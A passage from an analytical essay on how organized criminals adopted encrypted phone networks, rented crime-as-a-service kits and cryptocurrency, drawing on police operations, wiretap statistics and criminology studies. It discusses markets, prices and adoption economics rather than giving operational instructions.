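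Undercover officers posed as traffickers and recorded Phantom Secure's chief executive, Vincent Ramos, agreeing that the company's phones were made for drug trafficking, so American investigators did not need to break the phones' encryption. Ramos pleaded guilty and was sentenced in 2019 to nine years in prison.

French gendarmes traced Encrochat's servers to northern France, and in spring 2020 they used them to send the phones software that copied messages from the handsets, where the text was readable. The company noticed in June and told its customers to throw their phones away, but by then the police had been reading their messages for more than two months. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted 6,558 arrests worldwide by June 2023 and close to 900 million euros in criminal money seized or frozen.

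Many of Encrochat's users moved to Sky ECC, according to Europol. Belgian, Dutch and French police were already investigating that network, and by mid-February 2021 they could follow the messages of about 70,000 users. They made mass arrests in March.

Some of Sky's customers then moved to Anom, a network that the FBI owned. After Phantom Secure closed, a former distributor who was developing Anom as a new encrypted phone had offered it to the FBI in return for money and the chance of a lighter sentence. The FBI and the Australian police had a master key built in that was attached to every message, so they could store and read a copy. The distributor supplied the first fifty or so phones to contacts in Australia who had sold for Phantom Secure. *Dark Wire* (2024), Joseph Cox's book about Anom, describes the FBI in effect running a technology start-up, with demanding resellers and programmers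 who did not know who they were working for.

Anom had about 3,000 active users before the Sky arrests and about 9,000 two or three months later. In June 2021 the police revealed the operation and announced more than 800 arrests. They had collected 27 million messages.

The networks that police closed afterwards were much smaller. Exclu had about 3,000 users when Dutch police and their partners closed it in early 2023. Matrix, which French and Dutch police shut down in December 2024, had at least 8,000 accounts. When Australian police and others closed Ghost in September 2024, Europol said that takedowns had fragmented the market and that criminals were using less established or custom-built tools alongside ordinary apps.

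The phones were a bad purchase for many customers, since the police read messages on Ennetcom, Encrochat, Sky ECC and Anom within about five years. Still, users who lost one packaged phone service commonly bought another. They seem to have blamed the supplier and still trusted the product. They may also have had little choice, because a group in the middle of a shipment needs to talk to its partners that week. This evidence is biased, though, because the police have good records of traffickers who moved from one monitored network to the next, and almost none of those who switched to a free app or stopped using phones for business.

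### Encryption that nobody had to choose

Technology companies also built end-to-end encryption into ordinary messaging. Apple did so with iMessage in 2011. WhatsApp finished turning it on for all its users, then more than a billion people, in April 2016, and Meta made it the default for personal chats in Facebook Messenger in late 2023. A criminal who already used WhatsApp to arrange meetings did not have to do anything to start using encryption, because the app creates the keys and fetches those of the user's contacts in the background. Most contacts already have the app, so a criminal rarely has to persuade a partner to install it.

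The pattern in American wiretap figures changed in the same period. The table combines state and federal figures from the Administrative Office's reports for 2012 to 2025.

| Year | Wiretaps authorized | Met encryption | Could not be read | Share that met encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,395 | 15 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 2013 | 3,576 | 41 | 9 | 1.1% |
| 2014 | 3,554 | 25 | 4 | 0.7% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
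| 2016 | 3,168 | 125 | 101 | 3.9% |
| 2017 | 3,813 | 159 | 134 | 4.2% |
| 2018 | 2,937 | 220 | 192 | 7.5% |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 | 14.4% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16.7% |
| 2021 | 2,245 | 359 | 332 | 16.0% |
| 2022 | 2,406 | 478 | 441 | 19.9% |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 425 | 22.5% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 26.5% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 30.3% |

The 2013 encryption figures, which also appear in EPIC's *Federal and State Wiretaps Up 5% in 2013 According to Annual Report* (2014), cover only state wiretaps. The rows leave out wiretaps that prosecutors reported late, though the four failures to decrypt listed for 2012 may include some from earlier years. Those four were the first since the count began.

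The number of wiretaps in which investigators encountered encryption rose almost tenfold between 2015 and 2016, the year WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, and kept rising for most of the next decade. The kind of encryption also seems to have changed. Investigators could read the messages in 21 of 25 cases in 2014 but failed in 486 of 525 (93%) in 2025, which is consistent with suspects moving to systems in which no company holds the keys.

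Investigators seem to avoid wiretaps that they expect to be unreadable. An FBI spokesman said in 2016 that "agents now recognize when they are likely to encounter encryption" and do not waste time on those wiretaps (The Washington Times, 2016). Total wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, but partly for other reasons. California's applications halved in 2016 (the office's *Wiretap Report 2016*), and officials attributed the drop in 2020 mainly to the pandemic (the *Wiretap Report 2020*). The decline in 2025 came largely from the Drug Enforcement Administration, which had cleared a backlog of cases the year before.

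Agents could also encounter encryption without recording it. In April 2013 the news site CNET published an internal Drug Enforcement Administration note warning that investigators could not intercept iMessages sent between Apple devices. The wiretap report for that year lists only 41 state cases, which seems low for a problem serious enough to prompt an internal warning. Part of the later rise may therefore reflect better record-keeping.

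The counts depend on forms that prosecutors fill in. A 2021 Federal Judicial Center study, which the law firm Zuckerman Spaeder quotes in *Warranted Wiretapping*, warned that potentially every county prosecutor had a unique interpretation of what to report. Some prosecutors send nothing, and for 2025 the office had no prosecutor's data on 329 of the 1,735 wiretaps. If the encryption figures come only from the remaining 1,406, the share that met encryption was 37% rather than 30%. The series is also American, so it is of little use for studying Encrochat and Sky ECC, which sold mostly outside the United States. It also counts wiretaps, several of which may target the same group.

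Other American data are no better. Amy Hess, then a senior FBI official, admitted in 2015 that the bureau had done "a really bad job collecting empirical data", according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). The FBI preferred to cite counts of locked devices. Techdirt's *2015 Wiretap Report Doesn't Have Much To Say About Encryption* (2016) reported that the bureau's laboratories received about 4,000 devices in the six months to March 2016 and could not unlock about 500 of them. But in 2018 the bureau conceded that it had greatly overcounted the locked phones it cited in public. It had claimed nearly 7,800 in a year, when the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Locked phones also involve a different kind of encryption, which protects stored data. Denning and Baugh were right that its use would grow, but it grew because phone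 makers began encrypting storage automatically.

Police outside the United States describe criminals' use of encryption as routine. *Does Information Communication Technology facilitate or solve crime?* (Kirby and Phythian, 2025) reports interviews with 62 people who had experience of tackling organized crime in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. They said offenders had used technology, above all encrypted communication, to exploit global markets. The interviews cannot show when this change happened, and some participants were recruited on the recommendation of others, which may have made their views more alike.

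Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), its yearly assessment of internet crime, reports widespread criminal use of end-to-end encrypted platforms and says it creates "significant investigative blind spots". Offenders use both commercial apps and decentralised protocols, which no single company runs. Dark web markets and forums now connect with encrypted messaging apps, so a buyer may find a seller in one place and do business in another. Europol gives no count of users, and it has an interest in the matter because it is asking for new rules and closer cooperation from service providers. The basic claim is still easy to believe, since billions of people use these apps.

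### Which explanation fits the dates

Price is the weakest explanation for when criminals took up encryption. PGP had been free for seventeen years when Phantom Secure opened, and Encrochat's customers paid about 4,000 euros for a phone and its first year of service. A falling price cannot explain why people went from refusing a free product to buying an expensive one.

Lack of skill explains why criminals were slow to take up encryption, but users never became more skilled. The volunteers Ruoti and colleagues tested in 2015 were no better at using PGP than those Whitten and Tygar tested in 1999. Use spread when suppliers removed the need for skill, first for people who could pay and later for everyone with a smartphone. Both changes came before the growth in use, as this explanation requires. Dark web sellers are a plausible exception, since they had more to gain from PGP and less to learn.

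Encrochat and Sky ECC were at their largest in 2020 and 2021, even though WhatsApp and Signal had been free, simple and encrypted since 2016, so ease of use alone cannot explain why criminals paid for special phones. A WhatsApp account needs a phone number and exposes whom its owner contacts and when. The paid phones offered some distance from the owner's identity, a way to erase evidence, technical support, and contacts whom somebody had vouched for. The arrests showed that some of this was an illusion, but customers could not have known that from the sales pitch.

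The vouched-for contacts created a network effect, which explains, as packaging does not, why users moved together so quickly from one supplier to the next. It probably also explains why Sky's customers were concentrated in a few countries, with about a fifth in Belgium and the Netherlands. It does not explain when criminals began using encryption. The first owner of a phone that works only with others of its kind has nobody to call, and the first PGP users in 1991 had the same problem. Phantom Secure could get started because its phones were easy enough for a whole group to adopt at once.

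Fear of wiretaps must be part of the reason criminals bought encrypted phones, but it doesn't explain the timing well. Traffickers feared wiretaps long before 2008, and they spoke in code, changed phones or met in person. American judges authorized 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, up from 1,839 in 2006, yet investigators encountered encryption only six times. Fear is a better explanation of where the phones sold. Dutch police were tapping more than 20,000 phone numbers a year in the early 2010s, a very high number for a country of that size, and Dutch criminals were among the keenest customers. But Rotterdam is also one of Europe's main entry points for cocaine, so the Netherlands would have had plenty of rich customers anyway.

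The spread of smartphones is a more serious rival explanation, though smartphones and packaging were probably both necessary. PGP needed a computer and email, and a courier in a van had neither. Phones that could handle encrypted messages and mobile data became common in the late 2000s, when Phantom Secure started, so traffickers may have been waiting for suitable hardware, as ransomware gangs waited for cryptocurrency. But smartphones alone were not sufficient. PGP software for BlackBerrys was on sale years before traffickers adopted it in large numbers, and the sellers who succeeded were those who installed and maintained it for their customers.

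Packaging is the best single explanation of when criminals adopted encryption, and network effects best explain which product they chose. The adoption lag was about seventeen years for traffickers who would have had to run the software themselves, and close to zero for those already using WhatsApp in 2016.

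## Renting instead of building: crime-as-a-service kits

Drug traffickers adopted encryption when suppliers did the difficult parts for them. Suppliers of computer crime tools eventually did even more for their customers. They first sold programs, but many buyers could not run them, so the suppliers began running the programs themselves and charging for access. By the late 2010s, someone with no technical knowledge could pay about $20 to knock a website offline. It is less clear that the same person could commit serious crimes with rented tools, because a rented tool usually does only one of the several jobs a crime requires.

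### From tools to services

In 2010 the basic kit for Zeus, a program that stole online banking details, cost $3,000 to $4,000, and some add-ons cost thousands more. Its code leaked the next year, and anyone could then get it for free. According to Collier and colleagues, many people who got it found it hard to use, so others began to earn money by setting it up and maintaining it for them.

Other suppliers stopped handing over the tool. Building and running a botnet takes skill and constant attention, so a small number of full-time operators began renting theirs out. Customers only have to say what the botnet should do, without learning how it works.

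Suppliers have reasons to rent out software rather than sell it. A buyer can easily copy a program and resell it. On Darkode, a closed forum for skilled offenders, 12 of 160 recorded disputes concerned people who had passed on a product without its author's permission or charged for something free (Lusthaus, *The Cybercrime Industry*, 2025). Customers cannot copy a service that runs on the supplier's servers. Malicious software also becomes less effective as antivirus companies learn to recognize it, and one supplier can update it for every customer more cheaply than they could each do it themselves.

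The largest gain from renting probably comes from reaching people who could never have used the program on their own. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supplier can sell a tool to 20 skilled buyers at $1,000 each, for $20,000 in total. If the supplier instead runs the tool for 200 unskilled customers at $50 a month, it takes in $120,000 a year. Renting then earns more than selling in the first year as long as upkeep costs less than $100,000.

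Renting also suits the customers, because they can skip most of the learning and pay out of what they earn from the crimes. But the supplier has to keep running the service, and its servers hold customer records that would be useful to the police.

### Four kinds of kit

The prices in this table come from police, journalists and security companies, and they are advertised or typical rates.

| Service | Kind | Price, or supplier's share | What the customer still had to do |
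|---|---|---|---|
| Blackhole, from 2010 | Exploit kit | $500 a month on the supplier's server, or $1,500 for a year's licence | Provide malware and victims, then make money from the infected computers |
| vDOS, up to 2016 | Booter | $20–200 a month | Name a target |
| Cerber, 2016 | Ransomware | 40% of each ransom | Spread it to victims' computers |
| DarkSide, 2021 | Ransomware | 25% of small ransoms, falling to 10% of the largest | Break into a company |
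| LabHost, up to 2024 | Phishing kit | About $249 a month | Send messages to victims, then use the stolen details |
| Qilin, 2025 | Ransomware | 15–20% of each ransom | Break into a company |

A booter is a website that rents out denial-of-service attacks, which are traffic floods of the kind a botnet can produce. Prices started at $20 an attack, and some booters sold subscriptions with unlimited attacks (van Wegberg, *Outsourcing Cybercrime*, 2020). This is the most complete of the four kinds, because the attack is the whole crime. It is hard for customers to make money from an attack unless they have a rival to harm or a victim who will pay to make it stop.

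An exploit kit sits on a web server, checks visitors' browsers for known flaws and uses one of them to install malicious software. Buyers of the first kits, in about 2006, had to run them on their own servers. The author of a later kit, Blackhole, also offered to host it for customers, and had more than a thousand of them by the time Russian police arrested him in 2013. Customers still needed visitors to infect. They could avoid some of that work by using what van Wegberg calls the pay-per-install market, in which a supplier puts the customer's malware on computers it already controls. In 2011 Juan Caballero and colleagues found that such suppliers charged $100 to $180 per thousand computers in the United States or Britain, but only $7 or $8 in the cheapest regions. Prices seem to have depended on how much money a customer could hope to make from the victims.

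Users of early phishing kits had to install the copied login pages on a website themselves. Many kits were free, but Marco Cova and colleagues examined free kits in 2008 and found that the kits often sent the stolen details to a third party as well, so an inexperienced phisher might unknowingly be working for the kit's author. LabHost, which ran from 2021 to 2024, hosted the pages itself and gave subscribers a control panel and customer support. Subscribers picked a bank or delivery company to imitate and sent out the messages.

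Ransomware suppliers usually charge their affiliates a share of the ransom instead of a fixed fee, and that share has tended to fall. Cerber's supplier kept 40% in 2016, when affiliates mostly infected home computers in bulk. By 2021, affiliates were breaking into companies for ransoms in the millions, and DarkSide kept as little as 10%. The decline wasn't steady, since a small service called Tox had asked for only 20% in 2015. The most likely reason for the decline is that malware became easier to find while people who could break into companies did not, so suppliers had to compete for them.

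### Which parts an offender can buy

No service in the table covers a whole profitable crime, so offenders have to decide which of the remaining parts to buy and which to do themselves. Economists call the study of this choice in lawful firms transaction cost economics. Its main idea, developed by the economist Oliver Williamson, is that a firm compares the price of a part with the trouble of finding a seller, agreeing on terms and making sure it gets what it paid for.

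The size of that problem depends largely on what Williamson called asset specificity, written k, the degree to which an item is tied to one particular buyer, seller or use. When k is zero, the item is interchangeable with others of its kind, and a customer who gets poor service goes elsewhere. As k rises, each side has put money or work into something that is worth little to anyone else, which the other side can exploit. The two then need a safeguard, such as a guarantee or a contract. If they cannot arrange one, they will deal only with people they already know, or the buyer will make the item in-house.

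*Plug and Prey?* applied transaction cost economics to cybercrime in 2018. The theory predicts that strangers can trade standard items on open markets, because one booter is much like another, while customized malware stays in small invitation-only circles or inside the group that uses it. Criminals also can't enforce deals in court, which presumably makes them give up on outside suppliers sooner than a lawful firm would.

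To test the prediction, Rolf van Wegberg and colleagues used copies of eight markets made between June 2011 and May 2017, from the first Silk Road to AlphaBay, the largest of its day. They examined eight known ways of making money from cybercrime, including ransomware, card fraud and click fraud, and identified 13 components that an offender might outsource. After they excluded drug listings, 44,060 listings remained, with about 564,000 recorded transactions. They sorted 1,500 listings by hand and used these to train a program that sorted the rest with a precision of 78%. They estimated revenue from buyer reviews, using the price shown at the time of each review.

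The markets sold at least $15 million in cybercrime goods over six years. Over $8 million of that came from goods for committing further crimes, and nearly $7 million from goods people bought for their own use, such as fake IDs and stolen Netflix accounts. The table breaks down the first group.

| Component | Listings | Estimated revenue | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | $7,864,000 | $14.85 |
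| Website tools and access | 664 | $286,000 | $8.72 |
| Email lists and spam | 550 | $97,000 | $7.34 |
| Phone services | 261 | $75,000 | $9.90 |
| Malware | 310 | $58,000 | $5.45 |
| Botnets | 125 | $47,000 | $14.73 |
| Exploits | 115 | $18,000 | $5.26 |
| Remote-access programs | 105 | $16,000 | $5.41 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $13,000 | $5.70 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,000 | $16.40 |

Cash-out means turning stolen or illegal value into money that the offender can safely spend. Listings in this category brought in 93% of the revenue, but they mostly sold the raw material for fraud. The best sellers were card numbers and stolen card details, followed by guides to making money and the recruitment of people to move it. Someone who bought a stolen card still had to get money out of it.

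Van Wegberg and colleagues found no listings for three of the 13 components: customer support for victims, malicious JavaScript, and web injects, which alter a bank's page in the victim's browser. The absence of web injects fits the theory well, because an inject has to match one bank's website, and the buyer needs its author again whenever the bank changes its pages. Buyers often had little choice among the components on sale. Two brands of ransomware dominated the malware listings, for example, though offenders use many other types. Monthly revenue outside cash-out grew quickly but stayed very small, rising from about $5,000 in 2013 to $15,000 in 2017. The researchers concluded that commoditization, the turning of criminal skills into standard goods, was "a spottier phenomenon than previously assumed".

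They acknowledge that their revenue figures are too low, because not every buyer leaves a review. They estimated sales of $223 million for AlphaBay as a whole, including drugs, while American prosecutors put deposits at about $450 million. Even doubled, the malware figure would be only $116,000 over six years.

The study is weaker on crimes that do not pass through this kind of market. Van Wegberg and colleagues contrast the tiny trade in malware with the FBI's estimate that ransomware earned more than $1 billion in 2016, and infer that something must still be holding newcomers back. But the FBI projected that figure from the first few months of the year, and Cerber's affiliates paid nothing up front, so they left no purchases on AlphaBay to count. The researchers acknowledge that affiliate programmes and subscriptions do not suit these markets, but the most successful services took those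 forms.

The 6,310 custom listings, each posted for a particular buyer, are also hard to reconcile with the theory. They took in $5.8 million. Some were for plane tickets and other things unrelated to cybercrime, but others offered a modified program or hacked computers in a chosen country, so strangers did some made-to-order trade on an open market.

### Trust between criminals

Criminals who buy from strangers online have no courts to turn to and cannot threaten a cheat with violence. Lusthaus asks how an industry could grow under those conditions, drawing on interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former offenders in 20 countries. The simplest answer is repeat business, because a supplier who hopes for more orders has a reason to deliver this one. A satisfied customer will also recommend the supplier to friends. One former malware dealer described this kind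 of trust as an analysis of the other person's "egoistic motives".

That works among people who know one another, and a forum may have thousands of members who don't. In the 1990s offenders mostly met in chat channels, which kept no record, so a cheat could start again the next day. The forums that replaced them around 2000 kept old posts, and buyers could look up a seller's past. Administrators then added rules that saved each member from having to check everyone else:

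- **Ratings and reviews** work much as they do on eBay.
- **Vouching** means that existing members, often two, must sponsor a new one. On some forums the sponsors have to compensate anyone whom the newcomer cheats.
- **Escrow** means that a respected third person holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive, usually for 3 to 5% of the price.
- **Arbitration** lets a cheated member bring chat logs to an administrator or, on Russian-speaking forums, to an independent specialist, who can expel the offender.

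The adoption formula should include the escrow fee, which buyers pay to protect themselves against being cheated, as well as the price of the tool. On a $30,000 purchase of stolen data, the fee adds $900 to $1,500. A buyer who cannot get escrow has to factor in the chance of losing the whole sum.

Darkode, which ran from 2008 until police closed it in 2015, had many of these rules and admitted new members only by invitation. Even so, its leaked archive contains 160 disputes. The most common complaint, in 22% of them, was that a seller had taken the money and delivered nothing. The median loss was $300. Administrators banned the accused in 12.5% of cases and made them repay in 9.4%, while most of the others ended without a clear result. Newcomers, whom kits are supposed to help most, were the most likely to report a bad deal, and half the people who complained were "guests", one of the lowest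 ranks.

Lusthaus points out that eBay has fraud too and that ordinary courts leave many cases unresolved, so he does not take this as a failure. He finds better evidence in what happened when the rules stopped working. In the mid-2000s an undercover FBI agent became an administrator of DarkMarket, a leading English-language forum, and arrests followed. Experienced offenders then withdrew into smaller groups where they knew everyone, or worked with people they could meet in person, and large-scale cooperation shrank. This account rests largely on interviews, and offenders may have had other reasons to leave the forums. But it fits the make-or-buy theory, because informers make it riskier to deal with strangers.

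Someone with access only to open markets could buy many of the same types of tool, but seldom the good ones. The exploits sold there had a median price of about five dollars and mostly used old techniques, while the developers of Blackhole and of SpyEye, a rival to Zeus, were members of the closed forum Darkode.

### The tedium of running a service

Renting moves the difficult work from the customer to the supplier, and most of that work is dull. Collier and colleagues held eleven interview sessions with people who ran booters and read what staff and customers posted on forums and chat channels. The staff looked for new servers when a hosting company dropped them, opened new payment accounts when they lost the old ones, and dealt with angry customers. One provider apologized to subscribers for having "more downtime than uptime" and promised them an extra day.

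Some booter staff liked the job at first because it was easy. One described it as running on "autopilot" while he smoked marijuana. Another lost all interest after almost a year and left. He said that creating a booter was simple, but supplying its attack power meant sitting at a screen for hours, searching for and sorting machines to use. The work also earned little respect, because customers notice a booter's staff only when the service fails.

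Boredom therefore drives people out of supplying these services and leaves a small number of suppliers with most of the work. New booters often resold the capacity of older ones, and one provider said that 70% of his capacity came from other sites. A market with dozens of brands may depend on a few people who have not yet tired of the work, and counting brands will overstate the number of independent suppliers.

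The interviews covered only English-language booters, which are near the bottom of the trade, and Collier and colleagues warn that established crime groups may be different. Some evidence suggests that larger operations have the same trouble. The ransomware gang Conti had salaried programmers, testers and recruiters, and its internal chats, leaked in 2022, showed high turnover among junior staff. Patsakis, Arroyo and Casino (2024), in *The Malware as a Service ecosystem*, list the other jobs a big malware service must fill, from exploit developers to on-call system administrators who look after hundreds of servers. Few groups can pay for all that, which is another reason most offenders rent.

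### What the customers achieved

Kits have certainly let many more people attempt cybercrime, but with mixed results that depend on how much of the crime the kit covered. Patsakis and colleagues make a stronger claim, that malware services let people with minimal technical knowledge carry out "catastrophic cyberattacks", and security companies and police forces often say much the same.

Booters, which carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee, spread to people with no technical skill because they required none. *Plug and Prey?* cites a study of victims which found that most customers were private individuals attacking other private individuals. According to British police, a teenager who ran one of these services made $385,000, so the supplier may have profited much more than anyone who used it.

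Phishing kits did more damage. Police said that LabHost's customers had obtained about 480,000 card numbers and 64,000 PINs. Estimates of how many customers it had range from 2,000 to 10,000, which works out to an average of 48 to 240 cards each. Customers who could not have built a fake bank website themselves were therefore able to reach many victims, though it is unclear how many of the cards yielded any money.

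The cheapest ransomware was often poorly made. Stampado, which sellers offered for $39 in 2016, and Philadelphia, at about $400, were the two brands that led the malware listings in *Plug and Prey?*. The security company Emsisoft soon released free programs that unlocked files encrypted by either one, so victims who heard about them did not need to pay.

Cerber was much better made, but its affiliates still earned little. Another security company, Check Point, estimated that in July 2016 Cerber ran 161 campaigns, infected about 150,000 people and took in $195,000. Only 0.3% of victims paid. After the supplier took its 40%, affiliates were left with about $730 per campaign for the month. A few affiliates surely did well, but most would have earned more in an ordinary job.

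The best figures concern LockBit, for several years the largest ransomware service. Britain's National Crime Agency seized its systems in early 2024 and identified 194 affiliates. Of these, 75 had never opened negotiations with a victim, and another 39 had negotiated but apparently never received a ransom. So 114 affiliates, or 59%, seem to have made nothing, although by the agency's account they had paid thousands to join. The agency had a motive to publish this figure, since it wanted to deter people from joining such schemes. But the figure comes from LockBit's own records, and the gang had no obvious reason to leave its affiliates' successes out of them.

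A ransomware affiliate who earns nothing can still ruin a victim, because encrypted files are lost whether or not anyone pays. Income is therefore a poor measure of harm, but it is a better measure of adoption, since people who make no money from a method usually give it up.

Kits most helped offenders who already had a skill that was hard to buy. Europol describes Scattered Spider, a mostly English-speaking collective, as known for talking its way into company networks. It didn't need to write ransomware because it could become an affiliate of a group that did. In April 2025, attackers whom the press linked to Scattered Spider hit the British retailer Marks & Spencer, reportedly with ransomware from the DragonForce service. The company expected to lose about £300 million in profit. Neither the attackers nor DragonForce would likely have managed this alone. Renting removes the need for one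 group to have every skill, but it does not enable beginners to commit serious crime.

### Services in 2025 and 2026

The supply of ransomware services has kept growing. Europol counted more than 120 active brands in 2025. Many were short-lived, and different brands often shared administrators, affiliates and money-laundering arrangements. In its 2026 assessment, Europol sorts the groups by how they take on partners, and the resulting categories look much like those in the make-or-buy theory.

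Public programmes accept almost anyone. LockBit, which was trying to recover from the police operation, offered its new version in September 2025 for about $500. Semi-closed groups recruit affiliates they consider skilled and trustworthy. Closed groups such as Cl0p write their own malware, run most of their own servers and carry out their own attacks. Because they buy little, they seldom appear in the records that police seize from suppliers, so Europol's picture of them is probably the least complete.

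Public ransomware programmes now compete on service as well as price. Qilin has added denial-of-service attacks to help affiliates pressure victims. DragonForce will analyse stolen data and write extortion letters and call scripts, for a fee that can exceed 20% of the ransom. These services only help affiliates who have already broken into a company.

Open markets, by contrast, have become less reliable. Europol reports that general-purpose dark web markets close sooner than they used to, and that administrators plan in advance how to disappear with their customers' money. Escrow on these markets therefore offers less protection, and trade has moved to smaller sites that specialize in one kind of goods and sometimes vet their members. Some fraud networks have also stopped renting "bulletproof" hosting from companies that ignore complaints and police requests, and have installed their own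 servers. Transaction cost economics would predict this, because when a supplier becomes more likely to cheat its customers or lead the police to them, groups that can afford to will do the work themselves.

Other services have become more like ordinary businesses. Criminals can rent cryptocurrency drainers, programs that empty a victim's digital wallet once the victim approves a fraudulent transaction. In October 2024 one large supplier, Angel Drainer, took over its rival Inferno Drainer. According to Europol, state-backed groups that want to disrupt another country buy from the same suppliers as other customers.

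Some customers of these services are now well outside the cybercrime underground. In October 2025 police arrested seven people in a Latvian network that rented out anonymous phone numbers. It ran about 1,200 SIM boxes, devices that each hold many SIM cards, with 40,000 active cards, and its customers had used the numbers to create more than 49 million online accounts. Most of the offences were fraud, but they also included extortion and migrant smuggling. A smuggler needs untraceable phone numbers but has no reason to learn how a SIM box works, so organized crime groups are more likely to adopt this sort of service than an exploit kit or a botnet.

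## Payment and cash-out: how criminals took up cryptocurrency

Someone who rents a phishing kit or a phone number from a stranger has to pay that stranger, and later has to turn stolen money into a form that ordinary businesses accept. Cryptocurrency worked well for paying strangers but poorly for cashing out. Offenders who struggled to collect payment at a distance began using it in 2011. Most of those who were already paid in cash waited about ten more years, until brokers could exchange cryptocurrency for cash and back cheaply.

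### Money before Bitcoin

Drug traffickers collected banknotes, which leave no record and need no equipment, but they had trouble moving the notes abroad. They hired couriers or used brokers who take cash in one country and have a partner pay out in another, a system known in Chinese as *fei qian*, or flying money.

Online offenders rarely met their customers. Money transfer firms such as Western Union could send cash across borders, but someone had to collect it at a counter and often show identification. From the late 1990s many offenders preferred e-gold, an American company whose customers could use false names to send one another claims on stored gold. After US prosecutors charged its owners in 2007, much of the business went to Liberty Reserve in Costa Rica, which kept accounts in dollars and euros and charged 1% a transfer. Prosecutors shut it down in May 2013, saying it had more than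 a million users and had laundered over $6 billion.

Ransomware gangs that attacked home computers asked to be paid in prepaid vouchers. The victim bought one in a shop and typed in its code, which the gang then resold.

Bitcoin had no company that the police could close. A payer could send any amount to any country, and no bank could reverse the payment. In other respects it was worse than Liberty Reserve, because its price could fall by a fifth in a week, its ledger was public, and in 2011 few people would exchange it for dollars. Liberty Reserve's customers therefore had little reason to switch while it was open. Its closure in 2013 may have pushed them to bitcoin, much as drought may have pushed farmers to hybrid corn, but a steep rise in price was also making bitcoin famous that year.

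### Online drug sellers and ransomware gangs

The Farmer's Market, an online drug shop that later moved to the dark web, shows that sellers could operate online without Bitcoin. It took PayPal, Western Union and cash, and according to American prosecutors it handled about 5,000 orders worth $1 million between 2007 and 2009. Authorities arrested its operators in 2012, partly by following the payments.

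Silk Road, an online drug market, opened in early 2011 and took only bitcoin. Buyers paid into an escrow account that the market controlled. Tom Robinson of the blockchain-analysis company Elliptic writes in *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, that Silk Road had handled about $216 million by the time the FBI closed it in October 2013. Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, compare Bitcoin's role in these markets to PayPal's in the growth of eBay. Tor, the network that hides a website's location, had been available for years, so these markets had probably lacked only a means of payment.

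Online drug sellers adopted cryptocurrency early because they had no good alternative. Cash is also anonymous, as Foley and colleagues point out, but buyers can't send it through a website. Sellers who could reach customers in other countries for the first time could tolerate a volatile coin that was awkward to exchange.

Bitcoin was at first merely convenient for ransomware gangs. CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, let victims pay about $300 in either bitcoin or vouchers, which could easily cover that amount. Vouchers became impractical once gangs turned to large companies and wanted much larger ransoms. In 2021 the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid DarkSide's affiliates 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million, which would have required at least 8,800 vouchers at a maximum of $500 each.

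The Colonial payment also shows Bitcoin's drawbacks. Investigators followed the coins on the public ledger and recovered 63.7 of them a month later. By then the price had fallen so far that they were worth only $2.3 million.

### Why offline groups kept to cash

The best test of whether offline groups also took up cryptocurrency is the Dutch Organized Crime Monitor. Kruisbergen and colleagues found no cryptocurrency in its 23 traditional cases, and the only new payment technology they found was prepaid cards, in one case. Offenders hid cash, carried it abroad or spent it. One drug trafficker paid over €20,000 in cash for a Mercedes, spent another €20,000 on rent and had a contact pay almost €9,000 for a holiday. More elaborate schemes used faked salaries and profits, or loans that offenders in effect made to themselves.

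Four of the seven cases with a strong computer element involved Bitcoin: a dark web market, an exchange service for online drug dealers, and two gangs that stole from bank accounts with malicious software. A phishing gang and a gang that copied bank cards did not use it. The phishing gang sent stolen euros to money mules, people who let offenders use their bank accounts, and the money was then withdrawn as cash.

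Computer skills alone therefore do not explain who used Bitcoin. The form of the proceeds seems to matter more, since criminals who earned bitcoin had to handle it, while those who stole euros could choose whether to use it. Seven cases are too few to separate the two explanations properly, and the malware gangs, which were the most technically skilled, chose to move part of their euros through bitcoin. Police still seized more than €300,000 in cash from one of these gangs.

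Online drug dealers wanted cash too, and getting it was expensive. Ordinary exchanges often asked for identification, so dealers went to private exchangers, who met them in hamburger restaurants and coffee shops with Wi-Fi. The dealer sent bitcoin and received banknotes, minus a 7% commission. The exchangers sold the bitcoin through regular exchanges, withdrew the euros and used the cash to buy more. In total they exchanged millions of euros. Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and Kleemans, who worked on the same 30 cases, asked whether information technology removes bottlenecks from organized crime or adds new ones. For these dealers, it solved the problem of getting paid but made it harder to get cash.

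The commission helps explain why a cocaine trafficker would not switch to bitcoin. Kruisbergen and colleagues cite an estimate that smuggling cash cost cocaine traders 10 to 17% of the amount moved. Changing banknotes into bitcoin in Rotterdam and back into banknotes abroad, at 7% each time, would have cost about 13.5%. That is no better than smuggling cash, and it adds the risk that bitcoin's price will fall. This is only a rough comparison, because the 7% rate comes from one service and applies to one direction, but it suggests that traffickers who stayed with cash were not being irrational.

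Kruisbergen and colleagues suggest that, besides ignorance and habit, offenders may have feared the disadvantages of cryptocurrency or may be conservative with money in general. Organized crime offenders mostly invest in houses and in small businesses they understand, and rarely in shares. Kruisbergen and colleagues also cite a review of twelve years of Dutch police research, which found that offenders kept using the same few laundering methods.

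The police may also have missed some cryptocurrency, though they found it in four other cases from the same period. Dutch investigators in 2014 may have looked harder for bitcoin when the crime was online. But heavy use by traffickers would probably have shown up in files full of wiretaps and seized accounts.

### Brokers and dollar coins

The Dutch exchangers always had too much bitcoin and too little cash, and traffickers have the opposite problem. A broker who served both kinds of customer could avoid most of the cost of going through banks and exchanges.

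By the early 2020s Chinese-language money laundering networks were running businesses of this sort on a large scale. They had long matched drug cash with wealthy Chinese clients who wanted to move more money abroad than China allowed. A broker hands the cash to a client's contacts overseas, collects payment from the client in China and pays the trafficking group. According to TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), the networks charge traffickers relatively little because they earn most of their profit from the Chinese clients.

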